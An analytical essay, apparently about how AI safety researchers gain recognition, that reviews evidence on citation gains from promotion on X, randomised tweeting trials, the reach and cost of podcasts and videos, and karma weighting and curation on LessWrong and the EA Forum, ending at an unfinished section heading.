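The most direct evidence on machine learning comes from *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which studies papers shared by two X accounts, those of AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. Only these two met the study's criteria of having a large audience, regularly posting about papers, sharing new arXiv preprints and not mainly promoting their own work. The accounts shared these papers between December 2018 and October 2023, and the papers come from all of machine learning, of which AI safety is a small part.

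AK shared 9,171 papers in that time and Komatsuzaki 1,273, with a lot of overlap. The accounts shared half of the papers within 24 hours of their release on arXiv and 95 percent within a week, so few of the papers can have been famous already.

Weissburg and colleagues paired each shared paper with one that the accounts hadn't shared. Both papers had to be from the same venue and year, and have a similar number of authors with similar citation records. Among the papers that met these conditions, they chose the one with the most similar title and abstract. They found partners for 6,890 of AK's papers and 955 of Komatsuzaki's.

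| Account | Median citations, shared papers | Median citations, matched papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 24 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Komatsuzaki | 31 | 12 | 2.6 |

The abstract describes the shared papers' medians as two to three times higher, which slightly overstates the gap for AK. Both gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

### Allowing for quality that nobody recorded

Two papers on the same topic at the same conference can still differ a lot in quality. If AK tends to pick the better one, that paper would have been cited more even without AK's help.

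Weissburg and colleagues measured how often papers became "highly cited", meaning that their citations passed a chosen threshold. Before any correction, sharing appeared to raise a paper's chance of getting above the median by 19 percentage points, of reaching the top quarter by 16, and of reaching the top tenth by 9. They then used conference reviewers' scores to estimate how much of this came from the papers' quality. A post on X shouldn't change those scores, so if the shared papers also scored higher, the accounts sharing them were probably picking better papers, and their posts didn't cause that part of the citation gap.

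The calculation is:

ATET = E[Y − N | shared] − E[Y − N | not shared]

ATET, the average treatment effect on the treated, is here the average effect of sharing on the papers that the accounts shared. E means the average. Y is 1 for a highly cited paper and 0 for any other, so its average is the proportion of highly cited papers. Likewise, N is 1 for a paper that reviewers rated highly and 0 for any other. The numbers in this example are invented.

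| | Shared | Not shared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited (Y) | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Highly rated by reviewers (N) | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| Y − N | 8 points | −3 points | **11 points** |

Reviewers also favoured the shared papers by 4 points, so the formula attributes only 11 points to the accounts' sharing, rather than the 15 that a simple comparison would give. In the real data, the correction also made the estimates smaller, but all stayed above zero.

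The correction assumes that quality has the same effect on reviewers as on the people who later cite a paper, but novelty may affect the two groups differently. Suppose that the shared papers in the example were more novel, that novelty alone gave them their 15-point lead in citations, and that cautious reviewers rewarded it with only 4 points. Sharing would then have had no effect, but the formula would still give an effect of 11 points.

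Useful software could skew the formula's result in the same way. *GitScholar* (2026) reports that early reactions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, predict an AI paper's later citations about as well as its authors' reputations do. These reactions can't simply replace review scores in the formula, because a post by AK probably sends people to GitHub too.

The estimate could also be too low. The accounts often share preprints before a conference has decided which papers to accept, and a reviewer who has seen a paper praised on X might give it a higher score. The formula would then subtract part of the real effect of promotion.

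Weissburg and colleagues had review scores for only 939 of 7,222 pairs, or 13 percent. They couldn't control for the authors' institutions because the affiliation data was too patchy. This matters if a famous university attracts both AK's attention and citations. Matching papers by conference doesn't fully solve the problem. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell that were visible on arXiv during review more often than their scores predicted. Papers from other universities had no clear advantage of this kind.

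### Whose papers the accounts shared

Papers from American institutions dominated both accounts from 2018 to 2021, even though the American share of AI preprints fell slightly in those years and China's rose. Some of this may be an artifact of the data, because authors report their own affiliations, many affiliations were missing, and someone who works abroad for an American company often counts as American. Weissburg and colleagues don't accuse either account of deliberate bias.

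About 80 percent of the papers AK shared and 81 percent of those Komatsuzaki shared had male first authors, counting only papers where software could guess the first author's gender. That is slightly above men's 77 percent share of new American computing PhDs. *Fewer women amplify their scientific voices online* (University of Michigan, 2025) describes a study of 23 million tweets, which found that women also promote their own papers less. The gap was widest among highly productive women at top institutions. If curators notice papers partly because the authors have posted about them, women who post less would miss out on the curators' attention as well as the attention their own posts would bring.

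Sergey Levine appeared on 85 of the papers AK shared, more than any other author. The top five authors made 364 appearances in total, so they were on at most 4 percent of the papers AK shared. The equivalent figure for Komatsuzaki, who was more selective, is about 10 percent. None of AK's top five is known mainly for AI safety.

### arXiv and X in computer science and physics

Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz (2025) studied promotion by anyone, including a paper's own authors. They gathered about 18,000 computer science papers and 502,000 physics papers, but used only a tenth of the physics papers to estimate effects. The citation estimates cover papers from 2017 or earlier, so that each had five full years to gather citations.

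They built one model to predict a paper's citations and another to predict whether it would get the promotion. Combining them gives the right answer if either model is right, as long as no important influence is missing from the data. The controls included the venue, the date, the subfield and the authors' citation records.

The table shows the extra citations over five years. The percentages compare them with the average paper in the same discipline.

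| Kind of promotion | Computer science | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Posting on arXiv before the conference or journal | 21.1 ± 17.4 (30%) | 3.9 ± 1.1 (20%) |
| Revising the arXiv version | 18.4 ± 17.6 (26%) | 4.3 ± 0.9 (22%) |
| Anyone posting about it on X | 44.4 ± 8.0 (58%) | 6.9 ± 3.5 (29%) |
| An author posting, compared with only other people | 28.4 ± 11.2 (32%) | 0.8 ± 3.9 (3%) |

Computer science papers generally get more citations, so it is fairer to compare percentages. Posting on X had twice the relative effect in computer science as in physics. Revising a preprint, which has little to do with publicity, had a similar effect in both fields.

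The citation advantage of papers posted on X also grew over the first four years in computer science but not in physics. Bagchi and colleagues take this as a sign that news of computer science papers spreads by word of mouth. But people may have tweeted about better papers, whose lead in citations would also grow each year.

Papers that people posted about also gained citations that Semantic Scholar classes as highly influential, and the increase equaled 68 percent of the computer science average. The researchers had expected publicity to bring mostly superficial citations.

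The figure of 44 extra citations for X is the largest in the table, but it is less reliable than its narrow margin of error suggests. By the time of the study, people had tweeted about more than four in five of the computer science papers for which records existed, so the comparison group was the unusual minority with no tweets. The study also controlled for the total number of followers of everyone who had tweeted about a paper, which is always zero for a paper with no tweets.

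Given one paper that people tweeted about and one that they didn't, a model with that information picked the tweeted one about 97 times in 100. Few papers in the comparison group can therefore have resembled the promoted ones on every control, so the estimate has to rely on the models' predictions for papers unlike those they were trained on. The arXiv comparison has much less of this problem, but its margin of error runs from about 4 to 38 extra citations.

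### A study of 17.6 million papers

The largest study, *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), covers 20.9 million journal articles from 2012 to 2019, of which 17.6 million had enough information for the main statistical analysis. About 27.5 percent of the articles appeared in tweets, and 3.3 percent appeared in news coverage.

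Yang and colleagues compared articles after controlling for factors including the journal, the field, the authors' earlier citations and the rank of their institutions. Articles mentioned on Twitter were 5.7 percentage points more likely to be in the top 5 percent of their field and year for citations. For articles mentioned in the news, the difference was 19 points. Excluding authors' tweets about their own work hardly changed the result.

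These are correlations. Mentions in an article's first year were associated with a 5.8-point higher chance of reaching the top 5 percent, and mentions a year or more after publication with a 13-point higher chance. A late tweet can't have caused citations that an article already had, so the stronger association for late mentions suggests that people often tweet about papers because they are well known.

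Scientists who tweet are also cited unusually often. Even those with few followers had about five times as many citations as the average for their field and generation, and those with the most followers had about 15 times as many. They and their colleagues would probably be highly cited even without Twitter.

Articles from the top 50 universities received 30.5 percent of Twitter coverage, close to their 31.3 percent share of citations and well below their 42.7 percent share of news coverage. Twitter as a whole was therefore less tilted towards elite institutions than the press, although its users still favoured them. The study leaves out conference papers, where most machine-learning research appears.

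### Randomised trials

Random selection solves the problem of hidden quality, because with enough papers, good ones are equally common in the promoted and unpromoted groups. The best-designed trial is *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024). Eleven life scientists with active Twitter accounts each took one journal. Each month for ten months, a random number generator picked five new articles from each journal. The scientist tweeted about one in their usual style, with a link and a picture, and didn't tweet about the other four.

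In the five journals that supplied figures, people downloaded the promoted articles 3.9 times as often as the others on the day of the tweet. After three years, the promoted articles had about twice as many tweets, but only 7 percent more citations in one database and 12 percent more in another. Neither citation difference was statistically significant.

Other trials have had mixed results. The table gives average citations in four of them after one to three years. The figures for the public health and heart surgery trials come from Branch and colleagues' review of earlier work, and those for neurosurgery come from *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*.

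| Trial | Promoted articles | Other articles | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health journal | 4.11 | 3.65 | No |
| Neurosurgery journal | 5.35 | 7.09 | No |
| Eleven life-science journals | 13.4 | 12.0 | No |
| Heart and chest surgery | 3.1 | 0.7 | Yes, but disputed |

In the surgery trial, 13 accounts tweeted about each promoted article. An outside researcher reanalysed the data and found no benefit, but the original team stood by its result. A trial of 694 cardiology articles reported 12 percent more citations for the promoted ones. However, those articles were also free to read for a day, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for how much citation counts vary. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* describes a trial of 162 articles in which the promoted ones got more attention online but no clear advantage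 in citations after a year.

Critics of the public health trial pointed out that its tweeters had few followers, according to Times Higher Education's *Social media posts about research ‘fail to boost citations’* (2024). The journal had 403 Twitter followers when the trial began. This objection is much weaker against Branch and colleagues, whose accounts averaged about 15,000 followers at the start and 20,000 by the end. In a list of 307 academics in aquatic and fishery sciences, fewer than one in 20 had more than 10,000 followers.

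However, their trial was too small to detect a modest gain. It had 110 tweeted articles, and they calculated that they would have needed 330 to confirm a real increase of 12 percent and 770 to confirm one of 7 percent (3,850 with the comparison group included). The number of articles needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so 110 could have confirmed an increase of about 21 percent (1.7 times 12 percent). The trial would very likely have detected a gain of 58 percent, the size that Bagchi and colleagues estimated for computer science.

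Branch and colleagues' results are compatible with no effect and with a 10 or 20 percent increase in citations, which many researchers would be glad to have. Their conclusion that tweeting probably doesn't increase citations is therefore too strong.

### Why the right readers matter more than the number of followers

The average tweet in that trial got about 3,000 views but only 18 clicks through to the article. Accounts with more than 10,000 followers also tend to have about as many followers from the general public, who don't write papers, as from science. A machine-learning account that posts only new preprints presumably has a much larger share of followers who write papers.

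There is good evidence that visibility among specialists leads to citations. arXiv announces new papers in the order they were submitted, and some authors time their submissions to get the top place. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) separated papers submitted this way from those that reached the top by accident. In astrophysics, papers in first place had a median citation count 83 percent higher than papers further down. Papers that were first by accident still had a 44 percent advantage, and in two areas of high-energy physics that advantage was 38 and 71 percent. A difference of a few lines was enough to have this effect among the readers most likely to cite the papers.

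Melissa Márquez, a co-author of the Branch trial, told Times Higher Education that scientists mostly use social media to share information, not to discover findings in their own specialities. But in a more recent survey, from 2025, 78 percent of more than 10,000 academics told the publisher Springer Nature that they used social platforms to find research content and news (Graham-Clare, 2026, *Community and trust matter more than ever on social media*). That figure covers news as well as papers, so it doesn't show how many academics find work there that they later cite.

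Years of regular posting may also raise citations more than a single tweet does. Julian Nyarko and David Pozen estimated that law professors who joined Twitter gained 22 percent more citations a year, according to the abstract in The Faculty Lounge's *Law Professors Benefit From Social Media* (2025). They compared the professors with a synthetic control group, a weighted mix of other people resembling them. The gains were larger for those who often posted about their own work. But professors choose when to join, and some may do so just as their careers are starting to advance quickly.

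### Machine learning and AI safety

In machine learning, a mention by a large account that specialists follow probably brings a paper more citations. The speed with which AK and Komatsuzaki shared papers, the gap that remained after the correction and the accidental advantage on arXiv's lists all support this. The true gain is probably smaller than the raw ratios of 1.7 and 2.6, but nobody can say by how much. The evidence that ordinary authors gain citations by posting about their own papers is weaker, because the best estimate comes from Bagchi and colleagues' flawed comparison.

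Posting early on arXiv probably helps too, but it no longer sets anyone apart. By 2022, 90 percent of the computer science papers in Bagchi and colleagues' sample were on arXiv before the conference, up from 49 percent in 2013.

None of these studies measured AI safety separately. The findings should apply best to papers that resemble the rest of machine learning, such as an experiment on deception in language models, which AK could share like any other preprint. They provide very little evidence about conceptual essays on LessWrong, which have no conference reviewers and often don't appear in citation databases.

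The effect on a safety paper could be smaller than average, because specialists in a small field may hear about the paper from colleagues or the forums anyway. But it could also be larger, because a curator can put the paper in front of thousands of machine-learning researchers who never read the forums. David Krueger complained that safety researchers weren't reaching those people. Extra citations would still be only part of a reputation, since a funder or employer in AI safety may already know the author's work.

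Almost all of the evidence also predates X's recent changes to how it ranks posts, and some of the audience has left. Branch and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of nearly 9,200 scientists on Twitter, in which 54 percent had left or cut back their use in the previous six months.

A curator could test the effect on safety papers fairly easily. For a year, they would list every new safety preprint they were willing to share, toss a coin for each, and post only about those that came up heads. Because the curator would have approved every paper and chance would decide which ones were posted, hidden quality couldn't explain a gap between the two groups. With about 100 papers in each group, the trial might miss a gain of 10 percent, but it would have a good chance of detecting one as large as the gap for AK.

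## How much do podcasts and video matter?

Podcasts and videos reach many people who will never cite a paper, so citation counts can't measure how they affect a researcher's reputation. A technical interview may have a few thousand listeners, while the most popular video about *AI 2027* has more than 10 million views. Podcasts and videos differ just as much in who chooses the guests and how an appearance affects them.

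### Technical interviews

Daniel Filan's podcast, AXRP, is made for people who already follow the research. Filan (2020) described the format in *Announcing AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast* as an interview with a researcher about a paper they had written. Guests therefore need a substantial piece of work before Filan invites them. By June 2026 he had released 58 episodes, roughly ten a year, and four people had appeared twice. The guests included academics, lab staff and well-known forum writers such as John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy.

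AXRP's *Supporting the podcast* says the listener base is small enough that one person's feedback can be useful, but gives no number. CastFox's *AXRP* gives an automated estimate of 1,001 to 10,000 listeners for a new episode in its first month, a range too wide to tell us much. Even the low end could include many of a guest's possible employers and collaborators, though, because the field is small and few people outside it would listen to a two-hour episode on infra-Bayesianism.

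### Long interviews for a wider audience

Dwarkesh Patel interviews heads of AI companies, scientists and historians for a broad professional audience. His guests have included Mark Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In a progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that many excellent people ask to come on and that he usually refuses. He picks guests by asking whether he would learn a lot from two weeks of preparing for them. More recently, Patel (2026) wrote in *How I prep for interviews* that he spends about a week preparing for each one. Alignment researchers compete for these interviews with experts in other fields, including primatologists and battery engineers.

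Specialists don't necessarily think of Patel as part of AI safety. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) disagreed about whether to include him in their analysis, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* Chen, who works at the funding platform Manifund, wanted to include him because his fans include heads of state and the heads of huge companies. Abramovitch left him out because few of his episodes are about safety, and because nobody mentioned him when asked to name an AI safety YouTuber.

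The 80,000 Hours Podcast gives AI safety much more room. Its hosts also tell listeners what to think of a guest. 80,000 Hours released an episode in 2026 on Paul Christiano's Hinton Lectures and called him "One of AI's most careful thinkers" in the title. The description listed his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board, his part in inventing a standard method of training models from human feedback, and his former government job.

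### What a conversation adds and leaves out

An introduction like Christiano's is an endorsement, and listeners who trust the host will probably trust the guest more because of it. Forum readers see a name and a karma score, and have to judge for themselves whether the writer is careful.

Listeners also hear how quickly a guest can answer a question they didn't choose. An interviewer who has spent a week reading can ask for a missing step in the argument, and the guest has to supply it or admit they can't. The answer is useful evidence of whether the guest understands the subject, but the format also rewards people who talk well. A good researcher who pauses and qualifies every sentence may sound less competent than a confident one who is wrong.

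Podcasts and video convey exact claims least well. A guest describing the subliminal learning experiments could truthfully say that a model can pass on its preferences through lists of numbers, without mentioning that both models usually have to be built from the same base model. The preprint states that condition, and anyone can check the graph. Filan publishes transcripts, so people can search and quote his interviews, but someone who is only listening can't see which paper a guest means.

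Video can affect people more than text does. In July 2025, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* announced the charity's YouTube channel. One reader of the announcement had already read *AI 2027* but wrote that the channel's video about it made them more emotional.

### Who became famous through *AI 2027*?

At the end of 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that the two most popular videos about the scenario had about 9 million and 4 million views. The more popular one is *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, the first long video from AI in Context. It had passed 10 million views by March 2026, according to 80,000 Hours.

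Much of the personal recognition seems to have gone to the people who made the videos. When Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, those who meant AI in Context often just said "Aric", for its presenter, Aric Floyd. The channel's second long video, about the chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler, passed 3 million views without relying on Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario, so Floyd and his colleagues could now attract a large audience on their own.

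Short clips can also bring followers to the person who chooses and edits them, even when someone else is speaking. Michaël Trazzi, who makes the podcast The Inside View, also cuts other people's interviews into clips for TikTok. One clip, of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had about 1.4 million views, and roughly 11,000 viewers followed Trazzi's account afterwards.

*AI 2027* did benefit from the videos. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* linked to the AI 2027 team's own advice on what to do about AI, and the charity sent the article to its more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers. Nobody has published how many people followed the link. The best comparison comes from Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel that urged viewers to email their political representatives. About 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. At that rate, the 13 million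 views of the two *AI 2027* videos would have sent 325,000 people to the team's advice. The real number could be higher, because clicking a link is easier than writing to a politician, or lower, because a link is much easier to ignore than an appeal that takes up the whole video.

The videos probably made the scenario much more famous than the people who wrote it. This may not have mattered much to Kokotajlo, because a journalist or official who wants to question the forecast has to contact a forecaster rather than a presenter. A less established author might have gained very little from the videos.

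### Putting a price on attention

Abramovitch and Chen tried to compare video makers by the attention they get for each dollar. They first calculated:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

They then divided the result by the cost, counting unpaid work and subtracting advertising income. Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a random person in the world, and Abramovitch suggested it could be a billion if the only viewer were the US president. Qf, for fidelity, measures how well a minute of the video gets an important message across, compared with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Qm measures how closely the message matches what the person doing the calculation wants viewers to hear, from 1 for a full match to −1 for the opposite message.

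Abramovitch estimated that Miles's channel had cost $1 million over ten years and had 31.6 million viewer-minutes. Abramovitch gave the channel's audience a weight of 12 and set the other two weights to 1. Miles replied in the comments on the EA Forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), that viewers had spent 46.4 million minutes on his channel. He estimated another 74.8 million minutes for videos he made with Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, excluding the earliest ones. He said his grants came to only about $300,000.

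| Figures used | Cost | Viewer-minutes | Minutes per dollar | After weighting by 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's estimate | $1 million | 31.6 million | 32 | 379 |
| Miles's viewing figures | $1 million | 121.2 million | 121 | 1,455 |
| Miles's viewing figures and grants | $300,000 | 121.2 million | 404 | 4,849 |

The figure in the bottom row is almost 13 times the one in the top row, using the same weights. The bottom figure is probably too generous, because it leaves out Miles's unpaid time and whatever Computerphile spent on its videos. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to cover work Miles could have been paid for elsewhere. But another commenter pointed out that some of the grant money went to projects other than videos, which would make the videos cheaper still.

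Miles's figures also show how much a researcher can gain from somebody else's audience. More than 60 percent of those minutes came from Computerphile.

Abramovitch found that the good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average world income to watch would buy around 10 minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 24, with each minute counted three times because the audience is mostly American. Video looks cheap by comparison, and the advertising figures leave out production costs.

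### Objections to the weights

The weights are largely a matter of opinion, and Abramovitch's and Trazzi's differed by about a factor of ten for the same videos. Abramovitch originally credited Trazzi's TikTok account with 18 viewer-minutes per dollar. With the correct viewing time and Abramovitch's preferred cost of $26,000, the figure was 160. Abramovitch's three weights multiplied to about 0.1, which would reduce it to 16, while Trazzi's multiplied to about 1, which would leave it unchanged. Trazzi had first given his clips an even higher score for fidelity, but halved it after someone objected that people scrolling through TikTok don't pay much attention.

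Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a high weight because everyone he asked named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of him. But Abramovitch had found nearly all the people he asked at Mox, a San Francisco venue, and a local social event. Trazzi also objected that people were bound to remember Miles because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and one of the few who show their faces. The survey is good evidence that Miles is well known among people close to the field in San Francisco, but weaker evidence that his typical viewer is worth 12 random people, or three viewers of Rational Animations, an animated channel that got a weight of 4.

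Several commenters doubted that the hundredth minute of viewing is worth as much as the first. Under the formula, 100 million people watching for two minutes are worth the same as 3.3 million watching for an hour. Abramovitch wasn't sure he would choose even 4 million hour-long viewers over the 100 million, though he would choose 5 or 6 million. He therefore valued short videos somewhat more than his formula implied. When one commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, while Miles had 7.

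The viewing figures can also be misleading. For the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, the analysis compared a cost of $500,000 with 17 million views. Trazzi found that those views were for the institute's whole channel, and that the podcast had only about 1 million. Three videos about killer drones and nuclear war accounted for about 12 million of the rest. He also warned that some podcasts buy views through advertising. An episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes has 20 to 40 times fewer likes than he would expect if people had found it on their own.

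A more basic objection is that minutes watched don't show whether a video had any effect. One commenter compared them to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. The Existential Risk Observatory, which mostly works with newspapers and magazines, uses surveys to find out whether people change their minds, and reported a lasting change in about 22 percent of those exposed to its work. Drew Spartz, who makes the channel AI Species, suggested valuing views by what advertisers pay for them, since advertisers want audiences who act on what they see. He estimated that a view of a short clip is worth 10 to 100 times less than a view of a long video. But advertisers want customers, and Abramovitch would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a property developer in Miami.

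None of these measures shows whether anyone became better known. A researcher who wants a job may benefit more from reaching one person who runs a research team than from reaching a million other listeners.

### Who pays for it

Some shows earn much of their own money. Patel sells advertising, though he regretted that selling and recording ads left him less time to make episodes. Abramovitch estimated that The Cognitive Revolution, an AI interview show, cost about $750,000 over two years and earned about $500,000. Most of the other channels he examined depended on donors.

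| Recipient | Known funding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rational Animations | About $4.4 million in total | Open Philanthropy ($2.8 million), the FTX Future Fund ($400,000) and others |
| Robert Miles | About $300,000 | Mostly the Long-Term Future Fund |
| AI in Context's first video | $126,000, including staff time | 80,000 Hours |
| *Writing Doom*, a short film | $20,000 prize | Future of Life Institute |
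| Trazzi's TikTok clips | $2,000 a week | Donors on Manifund |

Lightspeed Grants and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future, have also supported AXRP. Filan also takes donations from listeners, partly so that he doesn't depend on a few funders. The FTX money ended when the company collapsed.

Funders have since begun to train new presenters. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* offers twenty people three months of paid, full-time work on videos and podcasts. It justifies the cost by citing an average of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar spent on AI safety video, but that average comes from existing channels, most of which had already found an audience. A commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's analysis pointed out that anyone judging whether to fund video in general must also count the channels that failed, and a programme for twenty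 beginners will probably produce several failures.

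## Do forum votes still decide who gets noticed?

Votes still largely decide which new posts readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum see first, though staff and software also choose much of what appears on LessWrong's front page. It has also become harder for newcomers to publish a first post there. Votes matter less to a researcher's standing in AI safety as a whole, because researchers can now reach readers and employers without them.

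### How votes turn into visibility

LessWrong users can cast a normal vote with one click or a strong vote by holding the button. According to LessWrong's FAQ, an upvote should mean "I want to see more of this". An upvote's value depends on the voter's karma, which is the total karma of everything they have posted. jimrandomh, a LessWrong developer, lists 16 levels of strong vote, and the table shows seven of them.

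| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page gives the same scale.

Suppose a newcomer writes a post attacking a popular research approach. Twenty newly registered users upvote it, and three regulars, each with 10,000 karma, downvote it.

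| How the votes count | Newcomers | Regulars | Post's karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per person | +20 | −3 | +17 |
| Everyone casts a normal vote | +20 | −6 | +14 |
| The regulars cast strong votes | +20 | −27 | −7 |

Three people can therefore outvote twenty newcomers. The newcomers can't counter with strong votes, because a strong vote from someone with no karma is also worth one point. A reader who hovers over the score will see that 23 people voted, but not that 20 of them liked the post.

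In *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, an EA Forum user was dismayed that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders. Few users get near that limit, though. Another participant noted that nobody on the EA Forum had 25,000 karma at the time, so the strongest vote there was worth 9 points.

Readers can also vote to agree or disagree with a comment, which doesn't change its karma. Somebody can upvote a comment for its reasoning and still mark it as wrong. The FAQ mentions this second vote only for comments, so a downvote on a LessWrong post may mean that the reader thinks it is bad or just disagrees with it.

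A post's karma then competes with its age. LessWrong took its ranking formula from Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives that site's version, which with karma in place of votes, and leaving out penalties, is:

score = (karma − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8

Age has the larger exponent, so every post eventually sinks. With these numbers, which LessWrong may have adjusted, a six-hour-old post with 50 karma scores 0.53. A day-old post with 100 karma scores 0.11 and would need about 700 karma to match the newer one. Early votes matter a lot because a few downvotes in the first hours can hide a post before most potential readers have visited the site.

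### What staff and software choose

Moderators review every new LessWrong post and decide whether it belongs on the front page. They want posts there to have lasting relevance and to explain rather than persuade. Other posts stay on the author's personal blog, and readers don't see them in the main list unless they change a setting. A well-argued call for a ban on superintelligence could stay on a personal blog even if everyone who finds it upvotes it.

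The team also picks about three posts a week to email to subscribers. In January 2025, the list had over 30,000 people, and more than half typically opened the email. A post that staff pick would therefore typically reach at least 15,000 readers, more than the news publication Transformer's total subscriber count in April 2026.

The team changed the default front-page list for people who log in. According to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, a commercial recommendation engine chose half of the new list, and the other half still came from the formula based on karma and age. The engine learns from what each person clicks on, reads to the end and votes for. The site also boosts posts about rationality and how the world works, a change the team made when AI posts threatened to crowd out everything else. An AI safety post therefore needs more karma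 than an essay on reasoning to hold the same place.

In early tests, people clicked on 20 to 30 percent more of the posts they saw. The developers then found that the engine did this by recommending the posts with the most provocative titles. Giving more weight to votes wouldn't have solved the problem, because people voted for those posts at least as often as for others. The developers instead made the engine take half its recommendations from posts more than a year old and only a fifth from the previous 30 days. The change reduced clicks somewhat, and it means that a new author competes mainly for the half of the list that votes control.

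In 2025, the team also replaced the front page's chronological list of recent comments with a feed meant to match each reader's interests. *LessWrong Feed* promised that the team would explain how the feed chose items and let people adjust it, although some suggestions come from the same commercial engine, whose workings the developers can't see. One user missed the old list because it let them know they hadn't overlooked anything, and because a reply to a fresh comment was more likely to get an answer. The list also helped newcomers, whose comments appeared on the front page for a while before anybody had voted on them.

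### Are people with more karma better judges?

Defenders of weighted votes think that people who have written many popular posts are, on average, better judges of other people's posts. One user recalled in *Vote strength* that LessWrong adopted the system partly to stop waves of newcomers from overwhelming the site and its culture. When Henry Howard asked users about weighted votes in *Poll* (2025), Toby Tremlett, who looks after the EA Forum's content, said that they helped keep moderation manageable, and usually agreed when readers voted a post below zero.

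A commenter replied that a Reddit forum about Excel was roughly three times as active and relied on volunteer moderators. Another answered that Excel users probably never have to deal with anything like the collapse of FTX.

Howard worried mainly about groupthink. People with popular opinions collect karma, which strengthens their votes, and they can use those votes to reward others who agree with them. One commenter illustrated this with two factions of 67 and 33 people who upvote only their own side. At first, the larger faction's posts get twice as much karma. If voting power rose in proportion to karma, each of its members would soon have twice as much power, and their posts would get four times as much karma, then eight times.

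The commenter acknowledged that the real scale rises much more slowly. If members of the larger faction have 10,000 karma each and members of the smaller one have 5,000, their strong votes are worth 9 and 8 points respectively. The larger faction's posts then get about 2.3 times as much karma, compared with 2 times if everybody had one vote, so most of its advantage comes from having more members. The earlier example of the three regulars is a better argument against the system, because there the weights reverse the result.

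Karma also rewards people who have time to post. One EA Forum user thought it absurd that their vote counted about three and a half times as much as the vote of a successful academic too busy to write there. A machine-learning professor who joins LessWrong to correct a technical mistake starts with one point per vote, no matter how much they know.

Another user reported that after they argued against claims about race and intelligence on the EA Forum, opponents downvoted their older writing, which reduced the user's voting power. The EA Forum and LessWrong both forbid such mass downvoting, though users doubted that moderators would notice it on a small scale. LessWrong's moderators can now take away a person's right to vote and reverse their past votes, which the old site's moderators couldn't do.

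Some evidence suggests that karma reflects quality. Matt Brooks and Alejandro Botas analyzed EA Forum posts from 2024 and 2025. Botas had language models grade about a quarter of the posts on the quality of their reasoning, and the grades from more capable models matched karma more closely. But he treated a close match with karma as a sign of a good grader, so the result isn't independent evidence that voters are right. The project also used the grades to look for good posts that voters had overlooked.

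Brooks also ranked authors by how many comments they attracted and from whom, using the same method as for X. Vasco Grilo, a prolific author, scored 8.9 times as high as Open Philanthropy's account, which ranked 37th. A few people get a large share of the discussion on the forum, although anybody can post there.

### Who gets into the Alignment Forum?

Karma on LessWrong has never been enough to get someone into the Alignment Forum. One interpretability researcher filled in the application form and expected a reply. The head of the LessWrong team explained that the team didn't answer applications and used the form only to collect information. It invited people it trusted who already had a long record of good alignment work.

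The researcher objected that outsiders could not tell how high the bar was, because the team gave no acceptance rate and no examples of people who had met it. They had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the forum, and warned that membership based on trust could look like an old boys' club.

The head of the team replied that members were more like a journal's editors than its authors. Anyone could submit work through LessWrong, which was easier than publishing in most journals. Researchers valued the forum largely because few people could post there directly. The team had also considered offering trial memberships, but expected people to be angry when a trial ended without an invitation.

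This explains why the forum has few members, but doesn't answer the complaint about secrecy. The team had discussed the researcher and decided that they didn't qualify, then admitted that it might have a blind spot. Work on understanding neural networks often appeared in ordinary computer science venues, which the team hadn't followed closely, so it could miss a whole line of research.

Authors could appeal simply by posting on LessWrong, waiting a day and then messaging the team, which would say within another 24 hours whether it would promote the post. Evidently not everybody knew about this option. The team received only one or two requests a month and could have handled ten times as many. Giving reasons for every refusal would have taken two or three full-time staff.

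In a later discussion, a user said the bar was so high that LessWrong had become the real alignment forum. The head of the team wished somebody would start another one, and considered closing the Alignment Forum. The user listed several alignment posts that they thought deserved more votes. Another person had read one of them and thought it was bad because its author didn't know the basic arguments about AI risk. The user withdrew that example but kept defending another, so at least one of the low scores may have been deserved.

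### Can people get noticed without the votes?

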